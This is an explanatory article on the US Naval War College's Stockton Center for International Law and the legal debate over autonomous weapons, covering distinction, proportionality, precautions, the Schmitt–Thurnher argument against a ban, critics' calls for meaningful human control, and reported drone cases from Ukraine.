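# The Stockton Center for International Law on autonomous weapons and military AI

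## The Stockton Center, its journal and the law it studies

The Stockton Center for International Law is the international law research department of the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, the Navy's school for mid-career and senior officers. Its civilian and uniformed lawyers study the rules that govern military operations, above all at sea, and publish a peer-reviewed journal, *International Law Studies*. Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The center has a place in the debate over them largely because of a 2013 article in which Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, then both on its staff, argued that the existing law of war could govern such weapons and that a ban was unnecessary.

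The center is part of the Center for Naval Warfare Studies, the research arm of the U.S. Naval War College. The college's *Stockton Center for International Law* page lists research, teaching, and legal advice to the fleet and other parts of the Defense Department among the center's duties. Its staff also give legal support to wargames, in which officers play out a conflict against an opposing team. The center is the "primary review authority" for the *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, which makes its staff responsible for keeping the manual current. The handbook sets out what the law allows US naval commanders to do.

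Its professors have also helped write unofficial manuals, including the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations and the San Remo Manual on naval warfare, in which groups of experts set out what they take the law to be. The manuals are not legally binding, but military legal advisers consult them. The department is small, with 12 professors and experts according to Harvard Law School's *James Kraska*, a curriculum vitae of the center's chair.

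The U.S. Naval War College in Newport has taught international law since it opened in 1884. Charles Stockton, a naval officer, lectured on the subject there in the 1890s, and his lectures led to the first volume of *International Law Situations* in 1895, the forerunner of today's journal. He later became president of the college and wrote the Navy's first code of the law of naval warfare, which appeared in 1900. The college set up a chair of international law in 1951, and the Secretary of the Navy named it after Stockton in 1967. In April 2014 the college's president, Rear Admiral Walter Carter, announced that the International Law Department would become the Stockton Center for the Study of International Law, according to the college's *NWC announces* (2014). The college has since dropped "the Study of" from the name.

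Two of the center's leaders, Schmitt and James Kraska, matter most for the subject of autonomous weapons. Schmitt chaired the department when the 2013 article came out. He and Sean Watts now lead a project at West Point's Lieber Institute to write a manual on the law that applies to AI in war. Kraska has held the Stockton chair since 2018, and a college news item of June 2026, *Stockton Center for International Law Hosts International Naval Warfare Workshop in Portugal*, lists him as chairman of the center. He came to the subject by studying the legal status of autonomous marine instruments in the early 1990s. He wrote on uncrewed naval systems in 2010, and in 2021 he published an article in the center's journal on commanders' accountability for AI weapons.

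James Crisfield is the most likely editor-in-chief of the journal in 2026, but this is not confirmed. A 2025 copy of the college's page for the center lists him in that post. An older profile, the University of Reading's *James Kraska*, gives the title to Kraska, while Just Security's *James Kraska* calls him "General Editor", which may be a separate and more senior post. In November 2026, the journal's home page had blank placeholders where the editors' names belong.

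### The journal and its authors

The editors of International Law Studies describe it as the oldest international law periodical in the United States and say that government legal advisers and military attorneys regularly rely on it. According to the journal's *Submission Guidelines*, authors typically write by invitation, and the invitations often come out of the center's workshops. Specialists then review the manuscript. The journal publishes long articles as well as "Situations", shorter pieces that analyze the law on a recent event in the manner of the volumes of the 1890s.

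A count of the journal's articles for and against a ban on autonomous weapons would be poor evidence of how international lawyers divide, because peer review checks the quality of an article and does not make the choice of authors representative. The center's own people also write a good deal of the journal. *Volume 108 (2026)* of International Law Studies has five Situations by Raul "Pete" Pedrozo, a longtime professor at the center, alongside articles by outsiders such as Michael Lodge and Kentaro Furuya. Kraska is the sole author of every chapter in *The Second Tanker War*, a special issue on the naval war with Iran.

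Articles in the journal are not statements of US policy. Under its standing disclaimer, the opinions belong to the authors and "are not necessarily those of the U.S. government", the Navy or the college. The disclaimer covers staff, including the chair of the center, as well as outside contributors.

Writers on autonomous weapons sometimes attribute work to "the Naval War College" when the person who wrote it has only a slight connection to the college. Staff members such as Kraska hold posts at the center and are paid by the college. Outside authors have only published in the journal, as Bill Boothby, a retired lawyer of Britain's Royal Air Force, did when he wrote all of volume 104, *AI Warfare and the Law* (2025). Workshop guests may only have spoken at an event. Li Qiang of the China University of Political Science and Law, who would not be taken to speak for the US Navy, was one of two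 speakers on a possible "accountability gap" for autonomous weapons at the center's December 2020 conference, according to its program, *Disruptive Technologies and International Law* (U.S. Naval War College, 2020).

Some people's ties to the center overlap or change over time. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a German professor, held the Stockton chair in 2003–04 and again in 2012–13, and has since written for the journal as an outsider. Rob McLaughlin, a professor at the University of Wollongong in Australia, is a non-resident senior fellow of the center, according to Just Security's *Rob McLaughlin*. The fellowship is a looser tie than a staff post but a closer one than writing a single article.

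### Workshops on military AI

The center held an early meeting on AI in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on December 3 and 4, 2018, with a Harvard Law School program on armed conflict and the regional delegation of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based body that acts as guardian of the law of armed conflict. The meeting was private and by invitation, according to the U.S. Naval War College's notice, *Artificial Intelligence at the Frontiers of International Law concerning Armed Conflict* (2018). It opened with what the college called "boot camps," which gave engineers a primer on the law and lawyers a crash course in AI. The center planned to publish articles from the meeting in its journal, and the ICRC ran a series of posts on its law and policy blog. The ICRC later called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons, which Schmitt and Thurnher had thought unnecessary.

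Two online events followed in late 2020. The U.S. Naval War College's *Autonomy* (2020) was a November panel on autonomous systems in peace and war, held with NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia. The December conference had sessions on autonomous vessels and on AI in the law of armed conflict, as well as the one on accountability. Autonomy has also been a small part of the center's yearly Cushing Conference, which deals mainly with the law of the sea. The programs of the fourth and fifth meetings included disruptive technology at sea, according to the center's *Alexander C. Cushing International Law Conference* page. The seventh, held in Manila in May 2025, covered "maritime autonomous surface ships", the shipping industry's term for vessels that can sail with little or no crew, according to the Stockton Center for International Law's *7th Annual Alexander C. Cushing International Conference*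 (2026).

The pace of this work increased from 2025, mostly because of the West Point manual. The Lieber Institute's page for the *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare* lists the Stockton Center as a partner and gives the dates of its contributions. The center held a workshop on AI in maritime operations in Copenhagen in January 2025. The college then held a five-day drafting session on maritime law and AI that autumn, and a meeting on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials in Copenhagen in spring 2026. The institute expects work on the manual to continue into 2027.

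The workshop with the clearest published result took place at the University of Reading, in England, on March 19, 2025. The university and the college convened it to examine the rules on when a state may resort to force, the rules on how it may fight, and international criminal law. Volume 107 of the journal, *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), grew out of the workshop and contains twelve pieces, including the introduction. Heintschel von Heinegg is among the authors, and Kraska has been a visiting professor at Reading. The same few dozen specialists in this field meet, review one another's work and invite one another to events.

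### The rules on attacks

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, is the body of treaty and customary rules on how war is fought. It applies to both sides, whoever started the war, but only once there is an "armed conflict". The handbook chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Armed Conflicts* points out that this term has a distinctive meaning in this law. Broadly, it means fighting between states, or sustained fighting that involves organized armed groups. Most of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns three of the law's rules.

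The rule of distinction permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives, never on civilians or civilian objects. A gunner may fire on a tank in a column of traffic but not on the bus behind it. The rule is difficult to apply because a target's status can depend on what people are doing. A bridge becomes a military objective when the enemy moves ammunition over it, if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Civilians lose protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain it as soon as they surrender. Detecting a rifle with a sensor is therefore not enough to establish whether the person holding it is a lawful target.

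Proportionality applies when the target is lawful but civilians are near it. It forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Suppose an ammunition depot stands beside an apartment block, and a commander expects a strike to kill ten residents. The strike may be lawful if the depot is supplying an offensive due to begin the next morning, but not if it holds only a few crates of old shells. The law gives no formula for weighing lives against military advantage. The test is what a reasonable commander would have expected beforehand, so unforeseeable harm does not by itself make a strike unlawful.

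Precautions in attack are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify the target and limit harm to civilians. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. If a warehouse full of weapons has civilian workers by day and is empty at night, an attacker who would gain just as much from a night strike must wait. If a bus full of children pulls up just before the strike, the attacker must cancel it where that is still possible. This duty to cancel is hard to meet with a weapon that nobody watches after launch.

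All three rules govern how a weapon is used. A weapon can also be unlawful per se, meaning that its nature makes it illegal in all circumstances. A biological agent that spreads through a population is unlawful per se because no user can confine it to combatants. A rifle is a lawful weapon, even though a soldier can use it to commit murder. Much of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about whether they are more like the rifle or the biological agent.

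### Treaty and custom

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, is the fullest written statement of the rules on attacks. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States signed but never ratified it, and President Reagan told the Senate in 1987 that he would not submit it for approval.

A treaty binds only the states that join it, while customary law binds states generally. Custom arises when states consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The United States accepts distinction, proportionality and the core of the duty to take precautions as custom, so they bind it even though it has not joined the protocol. The differences are in the details. The protocol requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. The Defense Department long denied that custom contained such a rule,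 but in 2023 it revised its law of war manual to have commanders presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The treatment of doubt matters for autonomous weapons because they work with probabilities.

Article 36 of the protocol raises the same problem. It requires member states to carry out a weapons review, a legal examination of a new weapon before its use. Lawyers have not settled whether customary international law places the same duty on other states. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) examines this among other questions.

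The protocol covers less at sea. Its rules on attacks protect civilians on land, including from ships' guns and missiles, but otherwise leave the law of naval warfare unchanged. Much of that law is custom or comes from treaties written in the age of the battleship, which helps explain why a naval law center puts so much work into manuals.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Defense Department calls a weapon system autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from a person. This definition, from Directive 3000.09 (issued in 2012 and revised in 2023), includes systems that a person supervises and can override. It excludes a drone whose remote pilot chooses each target, and an AI decision-support system, which is software that helps people find, rank or assess targets but does not itself fire.

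Navies have had weapons that meet this definition for decades. Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun with its own radar, mounted on a ship as a last defense against incoming missiles, which may leave the crew less than two minutes to react. Once the crew switches it to automatic, the radar searches for objects, the computer uses their speed and course to identify threats, and the gun fires and corrects its aim without a person choosing the target. Aegis, the combat system on US destroyers, links powerful radars to longer-range missiles. It also has an automatic setting, in which it engages anything that matches criteria the crew entered beforehand, unless someone intervenes.

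Such systems make mistakes. In the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metal strips, to decoy an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby US frigate, the *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode. It targeted the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*.

Neither Phalanx nor Aegis needs modern AI to do this. *Autonomous* describes what a weapon does without a person, and *AI* is one way of building it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) treats AI-powered weapons as a subset of autonomous ones, those that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. The distinction matters in the talks that states have held since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). A ban drafted in the Pentagon's broad terms would cover Phalanx, a defensive gun that many navies already carry,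 while a ban on AI targeting alone would not.

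## The argument that existing law can govern autonomous weapons

In November 2012 the advocacy group Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which argued that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with the law of armed conflict and that governments should ban them in advance. Three months later Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, called the proposal premature and legally mistaken. He and Thurnher, then an Army lieutenant colonel, expanded this reply in *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher 2013). They argue that autonomy by itself breaks no rule, and that people will continue to make the judgments the law requires. They add that the law already forbids using such a weapon where a less harmful one would do, and that people remain answerable for the results. They published the article in the *Harvard National Security Journal* rather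 than the center's own journal, and wrote in their own names, not for the Defense Department.

### Lawful weapons and lawful attacks

The two authors mainly object that Human Rights Watch failed to distinguish the legality of a weapon from the legality of a particular attack with it. Apart from specific treaty bans, a weapon is unlawful per se if it is of a nature to cause combatants unnecessary suffering, if nobody can aim it at a specific target, or if its user cannot control its effects. Autonomy has no bearing on the suffering rule, which concerns the injury and not how the weapon found its victim. Nor does autonomy make a weapon's effects spread uncontrollably, as a biological weapon's can. The remaining question is therefore whether an autonomous weapon can be aimed at a specific target.

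Here Schmitt and Thurnher compare autonomous weapons with the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq often fired them at cities, which was unlawful because they were too inaccurate to hit a military target there reliably. The Scud itself was a lawful weapon, because Iraq could have fired it lawfully at troops in open desert, and some Scuds did hit very large military bases without seriously endangering civilians.

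On the same reasoning, a system that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier may be lawful where there are no civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher give the examples of a tank formation in remote desert and warships on the high seas far from shipping routes. Using the system on a road that carries both military and civilian traffic would be unlawful. The weapon would also need a way to stay inside the area without civilians, such as a short range or a programmed boundary, and arguably a time limit, because civilians could enter the area later.

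Whether a weapon is unlawful per se depends on its intended use. An anti-personnel system designed for cities is unlawful per se if it cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, even though an army could in theory use it in the desert.

Schmitt and Thurnher also insist that the law may not hold a machine to a higher standard than a person. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was diving to attack, although the ship's computers had correctly shown it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots looked at two US Army helicopters from close range over Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down. These cases are good evidence that human control does not prevent terrible mistakes, but weaker evidence that an autonomous system would make fewer.

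This part of the argument is convincing about existing law but less effective against a ban, since governments can prohibit by treaty a weapon that existing law permits. They did so in 1995 with lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had fielded them. Schmitt and Thurnher acknowledge the precedent but think states gave up very little, because lasers that blind temporarily can generally do the same military job.

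### Judgments made before launch

Many of the law's tests call for subjective judgments, such as how valuable a target is, which precautions are feasible and how much doubt is too much. Schmitt and Thurnher accepted that machines would probably be unable to make these judgments for the foreseeable future, but argued that people would still make them, at an earlier stage. They were replying to scholars who had concluded from the machines' limits that autonomous weapons could not comply with the law.

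People make some of the judgments when they program the system, expressing them as numbers or other criteria that software can check. A commander makes the decisive judgment when ordering the system into a particular area. The commander has to understand the weapon's range, its blast radius and the values the programmers built in. If nobody can adjust those values, the commander must judge whether they suit the place and the moment, and not use the weapon if they do not. After launch, the software only compares sensor readings with the preset limits. If an attack would exceed one of them, the system breaks off the attack or requests instructions from a person. Schmitt and Thurnher liken the limits to rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may fire, which are often stricter than the law.

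### The tank example

Proportionality is the hardest test for this approach. US forces already have a standard procedure for estimating civilian harm from a strike, based on the weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the likelihood that people are inside. Schmitt and Thurnher see no reason why software could not make the same estimate. But a commander must then weigh the estimate against the military advantage of the strike, which is greater if the target is a tank firing on friendly troops than if it is a tank far behind the front.

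Their solution is for a person to set a limit on civilian harm beforehand for each type of target. In his first reply, Schmitt left the limit for a tank as "X" and required that operators be able to adjust it. In the joint article, Schmitt and Thurnher also accept a fixed limit if it is very conservative, and they say that one civilian death for an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. If the situation did not justify even one death, the commander would not use a system with a fixed limit.

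In this example, every figure is invented except the ceiling of one civilian death per tank. A commander launches the system during an enemy armored offensive. It detects a tank beside a farmhouse and estimates that a strike would kill two civilians, which is over the ceiling, so it holds fire. An hour later the tank is in an open field, the estimate is zero, and the system attacks. It then detects six tanks driving together toward the front. Schmitt and Thurnher would allow the software to raise the ceiling here, because tanks pose a greater threat together than alone. At two civilian deaths per tank, the limit for destroying all six would rise from six deaths to twelve.

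By 6 p.m. the offensive has collapsed. Schmitt and Thurnher also envisage advanced software that might lower the ceiling on civilian deaths for a tank that is driving away from the front, but it would not detect that the enemy army as a whole was beaten. A commander might now accept no civilian deaths for one more tank. The estimate of harm may also be wrong if families have moved into houses that were empty that morning. Schmitt and Thurnher write that the longer ago a person last set the values, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable the decision to use the weapon generally becomes. They give no time limit. The difficulty is greatest under water or where the enemy is jamming radio links, because the launch may be the last chance to change the values.

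The example's weak point is the number, which the article does not derive. Schmitt and Thurnher rely on the official commentary to Additional Protocol I, which gives commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgment" on proportionality. That is a fair reading of the law, but it means two reasonable commanders could program very different ceilings, and the system would apply whichever ceiling it was given hundreds of times.

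### Doubt about a target

Schmitt and Thurnher treat uncertainty about a target in much the same way. They regard the duty to presume civilian status in cases of doubt as customary law, a view the Defense Department long rejected. In their account, the presumption applies only when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate in the same circumstances.

A machine would need that standard expressed as a number. Software could assign values to what the sensors detect and add them up. A child-sized body would make it much less likely that the person is a combatant, while a weapon in the hands would make it more likely. A person would set the level of doubt at which the system holds fire. That level could be higher in heavy fighting than in a quiet area, and operators might change it remotely if, for example, they received intelligence that displaced civilians were nearby. Schmitt and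 Thurnher call the task "highly challenging" but possible in theory.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a system may fire when it estimates at least a 90 percent chance that someone is a lawful target. Even if its estimates were perfectly accurate, one in ten of the people it attacked at exactly 90 percent would not be a lawful target. Soldiers also accept some risk of this kind, but they aren't required to write it down. The law does not specify what error rate is reasonable, so programmers and commanders would have to choose one.

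Machines may also have an advantage here. A soldier who waits to see whether a stranger is armed may be killed, whereas an army can program a machine to hold its fire until someone shoots at it, when there is much less doubt that the person is hostile.

### Less harmful alternatives and accountability

Schmitt and Thurnher consider the duty to take precautions the key to the whole controversy, and Schmitt faulted *Losing Humanity* for leaving it out. An attacker must choose the means likely to cause the least civilian harm, as long as this does not sacrifice military advantage. Using an autonomous drone would therefore be illegal if a remotely piloted one would do less damage, with the same chance of success and no significant risk to its operator. The rule can also favor autonomous weapons. If an autonomous system had better sensors than the alternatives, or could carry a non-lethal weapon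 that they could not, a ban would leave commanders free to use the more harmful system and so put civilians at greater risk.

The restriction constrains armies least in the situations where they most want autonomy. Schmitt and Thurnher expect the United States to give up direct human control because remote links need large crews, are open to jamming and may be too slow. A remotely piloted drone is not a feasible alternative if the enemy is jamming its link, and a crewed aircraft may not be one if the pilot would be in serious danger. Schmitt and Thurnher admit that the rule leaves "a fair degree of elasticity".

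They deny that removing a person from the individual attack leaves nobody responsible. Someone who programs a system to commit war crimes is guilty of them. So is an operator who sends a system that cannot distinguish civilians from fighters into an area where the two are mixed. Commanders are responsible if they ordered such an attack, if they knew or should have known about it and did not stop it, or if they learned of it later and punished no one. Designers are not liable unless they built the system specifically to commit a war crime. In all these cases a person did something wrong, but critics are more concerned about harm that nobody intended or foresaw.

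### Autonomy in small steps

In 2014 the center's journal published *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by three writers from outside the center. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman are American law professors, and Daniel Reisner is a former head of the Israeli military's international law department. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) largely follow Schmitt and Thurnher on the existing rules and add an argument about why a ban would be difficult to write and enforce.

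In their view, armies will acquire autonomous weapons gradually. An early robot might look for the signature of an enemy weapon and alert an operator, who decides whether to fire. A later version might attack unless the operator vetoes it. The next might fire on its own and request permission only when it predicts civilian harm above a certain level. Each change is small and has a practical motive, usually speed. During the 2011 war in Libya, NATO's crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow to hit moving vehicles accurately in towns full of civilians, and the allies asked the United States for drones. Much of the technology also comes from civilian industry, including work on self-driving cars, and will advance regardless of what armies decide.

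A ban would have to draw a line somewhere along this path. Anderson and colleagues point out that a supervised weapon and a fully independent one have basically the same design. An army that can build a system with a human override can probably reprogram it to run without one. Even with the override, the weapon may be autonomous in practice if its supervisor is poorly trained or has no time to react. An outside observer could hardly tell the difference without knowing how the army uses the system in the field. A treaty that prohibited "lethal decision making" by machines would also leave it unclear whether a machine could attack a tank with a crew inside. States that stayed out of the treaty or cheated would gain an advantage over those that obeyed it.

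These are good objections to a ban on a level of autonomy. However, existing law has a similar enforcement problem, since an outsider cannot tell what limit a commander set on civilian harm or whether it was reasonable. A rule could also draw the line by type of target. The 2012 US directive let supervised weapons defend ships and bases against sudden attack but barred them from selecting people as targets unless senior officials approved an exception.

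### Three tiers of regulation

Instead of a ban or a moratorium, Anderson and colleagues propose regulation at three levels, which should develop at the same time:

- **An international instrument.** At a minimum it would confirm that the existing rules of war and the duty of legal review apply to autonomous weapons. It could go on to specify what commanders must know before they use one. It could also set design rules, such as a human override, a mechanism by which the weapon disables itself, or a minimum standard for sensors.
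- **National policy.** Each state, and above all those developing such weapons, would adopt its own rules on the same matters. Details could stay secret, but states should publish their general policies, as the United States did with its directive.
- **Industry and armed forces.** Manufacturers need to know what they may build, and militaries need operating procedures and rules of engagement. Lawyers would work with engineers from the start of a project and turn legal requirements into tests that a system can pass or fail.

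The instrument might be a treaty, a CCW protocol or a manual. The three authors favor something like the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations, with more direct involvement by states. The AI manual that Schmitt and Watts now lead at West Point is broadly similar. Whichever instrument is chosen, the three authors want states to converge first through practice and informal talks, because formal negotiations that start too early tend to lock governments into rigid positions.

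This goes well beyond *Out of the Loop*, in which Schmitt and Thurnher argue that the existing rules are sufficient and propose no new instrument. Anderson and colleagues also think the existing framework is the right one, but they expect it to need additions. Some of these, such as the override, would be policy measures that the law does not now require. They are also franker about the technology, conceding that people may be unable to predict a learning system's decisions or reconstruct them afterward, although they do not think this takes such systems outside the law.

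The articles also differ on the place of human judgment. Schmitt and Thurnher defend autonomous weapons partly by arguing that humans are never really "out of the loop". Anderson and colleagues say that regulation should have no built-in preference for a human over a machine. They care about which complies better with the law, so on their view meaningful human control is the wrong goal.

### The 2013 premises in 2026

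Both articles rest on claims about technology and military practice, some of which are now outdated. The most important is Schmitt and Thurnher's statement that no fully autonomous weapons had "even left the drawing board", their reason for calling a ban premature. Even then, the statement depended on a narrow definition that excluded Phalanx, Aegis and similar defensive systems. Anderson and colleagues wrote a year later that some autonomous systems had arguably been in service for years.

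By 2026 the claim no longer holds even for offensive weapons. A Ukrainian drone developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, told *New Scientist* about a trial near Bakhmut roughly two years earlier. According to Syzov (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, a Ukrainian account of the interview, the drones lost contact with their operator once they entered a set area, then searched for and attacked targets unaided. The developers report that destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers were found there afterward, so the link between the drones and the deaths is partly inferred. Shpodareva (2026), in *Без оператора і без зв’язку*, reports only that the drones may have killed people. The technology is not widely used.

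In the other case, a small winged Russian drone heading for a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall on July 6, 2026, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined this wreck and others and say they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian summary of reporting by *The New York Times*. Experts believe these are the first deaths that Russia has caused without a human in the loop, according to Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). The investigators' finding comes from one side in the war, and it concerns how the drone chose its target and does not show that the software selected the three people who died.

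Schmitt and Thurnher's predictions about why armies would want autonomy have been more accurate. They expected jamming to be one of the main reasons, and the Ukrainian drones could continue after losing contact. They also wrote that no country was contemplating weapons that would hunt without limits on area or type of target. The Ukrainian trial fits this, since the drones worked inside a set area. Less is known about what limits the Russian drone had.

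Their description of the hardware now looks optimistic. They listed sensors that can identify an object's material and engine type, listen to its surroundings and intercept its communications, to show that machines could tell targets apart. Ruberry reports that the Russian drone ran on an Nvidia minicomputer that is not sold in Russia but is available from resellers. A small, cheap drone is unlikely to carry so many kinds of sensors. Anderson and colleagues wrote in 2014 that no existing weapon could assess whether someone was a civilian, and Anderson and Waxman repeated the point in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (2017). The reports from Ukraine do not contradict them, because software that can pick out a vehicle or a building cannot necessarily recognize a civilian.

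The premise that machines cannot make subjective judgments is now in doubt. General-purpose AI models can discuss the proportionality of a described strike and give reasons, which no software could do in 2013. Whether they could do so reliably in combat is unsettled. Schmitt and Thurnher allowed for "revolutionary change" in AI, but such a change would also complicate their case, because their account of compliance depends on people making these judgments, and armies would be tempted to delegate them to a capable machine.

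Two other premises are harder to check. In 2013 the United States was fielding no fully autonomous lethal weapons and had no plans to develop any, apart from supervised systems for local defense. Schmitt and Thurnher expected that to change. The cases from Ukraine involve other armies, so they don't show whether it has. Schmitt and Thurnher also dismissed the idea that robots would "go rogue" as a Hollywood invention and compared any failure to a missile that loses guidance. That comparison fits modern AI poorly, because a system that learns from data can behave in ways its makers did not intend without any part breaking down.

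## The case for required human control, and what governments have chosen

Critics of autonomous weapons want states to legally require human control over the use of force. Some would ban such weapons outright, while others would permit certain kinds under strict limits. The critics doubt that an army can follow the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions once a machine chooses the targets, though few object to the rules themselves.

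### The critics' case

In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch imagined two children playing with toy guns near a soldier while their frightened mother runs toward them, shouting. A soldier can recognize a game and a parent's fear, but a machine might detect only two armed people and a third one charging. The group argued that telling civilians from fighters often requires reading their intentions, and that better sensors do not enable a machine to do this. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* (Klare, 2019) adds the case of fighters who arm ordinary pickup trucks and cover them with tarpaulins. Klare thinks a hardened veteran might tell such a truck from a civilian one, but a robot probably would not.

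Human Rights Watch also argued that human emotion can restrain soldiers, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. This argument is weaker, because fear and anger also lead soldiers to commit atrocities.

Noel Sharkey, a British professor of robotics, argued in 2012 that nobody knows how to compute whether a target is worth any civilian lives at all. His opponents Schmitt and Thurnher agree with him that combat will become too fast for human operators, and they quote him in support of that prediction. They expect armies to adapt to that speed, while Sharkey wants to use the law to resist it.

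In the same year, the philosopher Peter Asaro made an argument that does not depend on the state of technology. He compared the decision to kill with the judgment of a court. Due process gives people the right to have another human consider whether a rule fits their case, and in his view even a perfectly accurate machine could not satisfy that right. The comparison is stronger as ethics than as law, because enemy soldiers have no right to a hearing before an attack, and an artillery crew never considers them as individuals.

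In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots rather than a ban. He asked states to halt testing, production and use until they had agreed on rules. He accepted that such machines might save lives in some circumstances, but worried that states would find it hard to give them up after fielding them.

Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and any that target people. It would restrict the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, in places without civilians. Users would also have to limit the duration, area and scale of an attack and be able to intervene. In August 2026, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, again called for a legally binding instrument, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red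 Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Schmitt and Thurnher's example of a lawful use, an autonomous attack on a tank formation in empty desert, could also be lawful under the ICRC's proposed rules.

### What meaningful human control would require

The British advocacy group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and states have never agreed on a definition. Sharkey's is among the strictest. His scale runs from a person who finds the target and starts the attack to a machine that does both. In between, software may offer a choice of targets, propose one and wait for approval, or attack unless a person vetoes it in time.

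Sharkey rejects the veto, because people under time pressure tend to accept the machine's choice. He accepts approval only if the operator knows the situation around the target at that moment, has time to think about the target and the likely effects, and can quickly call off the attack. He puts defensive guns such as Phalanx in a separate category, which is a practical concession, since a crew with two minutes to react could hardly meet his conditions.

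Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) explains how human control can fail even when a person approves every strike. The group wrote this briefing for UN discussions in June 2026 about software that advises people on targets. It expressly excludes autonomous weapons, for which the group seeks a separate treaty. Human Rights Watch asks states to limit the speed and number of attacks to what users can mentally handle, and to require systems whose behavior users can predict and explain. Until such rules exist, the group wants a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions.

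The law requires only "feasible" precautions, and an officer with 30 seconds can do less than one with an hour. Human Rights Watch also argues in the briefing that an army that chose a faster system cannot use the resulting time pressure as an excuse for taking fewer precautions. This is persuasive where the army could have acted more slowly with little disadvantage, but less so where the enemy forces a quick response, for example by firing a missile.

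The drones in the Ukrainian trial near Bakhmut would fail Sharkey's test because they lost contact with their operator before choosing any targets. Schmitt and Thurnher could accept the same flight if the commander had good reason to think the area contained no civilians.

### Judgment at launch or at each attack

Additional Protocol I places the main duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who can only be people. The two sides agree on this, and the US government has likewise told other states that the law binds people and does not require a weapon to make legal judgments itself. The two sides disagree about how much a single human decision may cover.

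The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary and sets no limit on how long an attack can last or how many targets it can include. If a drone destroys six vehicles over four hours, a lawyer could count one attack or six. Many critics would count six, since otherwise a commander could approve a week of strikes with one order. Those who think human judgment at launch is enough can point to weapons already in service, such as Israel's Harpy drone, which Klare notes can circle over an area for several hours in search of enemy radars to destroy.

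The Harpy is an easy case, however, because an air-defense radar gives off a distinctive signal and civilians rarely have anything like it. The commander's advance judgment is much less reliable when the target is a truck, or a person who may be about to surrender.

Judgment at launch also depends on knowing what the weapon will do. Human Rights Watch argues that armies are fielding AI faster than they can test it, and that simulations and trials only partly show how such systems fail. Klare mentions an experiment in which image-recognition software repeatedly mistook a turtle for a rifle. Such unpredictability is a problem even for Schmitt and Thurnher's position, because they require the commander to understand the weapon before using it.

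States could settle much of the legal question by agreeing how long a system may operate, how far it may travel and how many targets it may attack on a single order. Testing could inform those limits by measuring how quickly a system's errors increase as conditions change after launch.

### Failures that nobody foresaw

A careful commander could send a system that passed its tests to a suitable area, and it could still attack an ambulance because of an unusual pattern in its sensor data. Schmitt and Thurnher would hold programmers, operators and commanders responsible for their own wrongdoing, but in this case nobody did anything wrong. War crimes generally require intent and knowledge, and carelessness is normally not enough under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that programmers and commanders would therefore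 escape punishment, and that victims would have little chance of suing the manufacturer.

Ordinary weapons can leave the same gap. The United States punished nobody for shooting down the Iranian airliner in 1988 and killing 290 people. In a 1996 settlement, it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability. Critics could reply that this is a reason not to make such cases more common.

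In a 2021 article in the center's journal, Kraska holds commanders accountable for the weapons their forces use, even when AI helps choose the target. This approach works better for military discipline than for criminal law. A navy can remove a captain whose ship ran aground while the captain slept, but no court would convict the captain of a war crime.

Repeated use also makes it harder to call a failure unforeseen. Suppose that, in tests, a hypothetical system attacks the wrong object on one flight in a hundred, and an army launches 500 flights. Nobody can predict which flights will go wrong, but the commanders know that about five probably will. Lawyers have not settled whether knowing an error rate counts as the knowledge that criminal law requires. Jonathan Kwik was still examining liability for such failures in volume 107 of the journal, in 2026.

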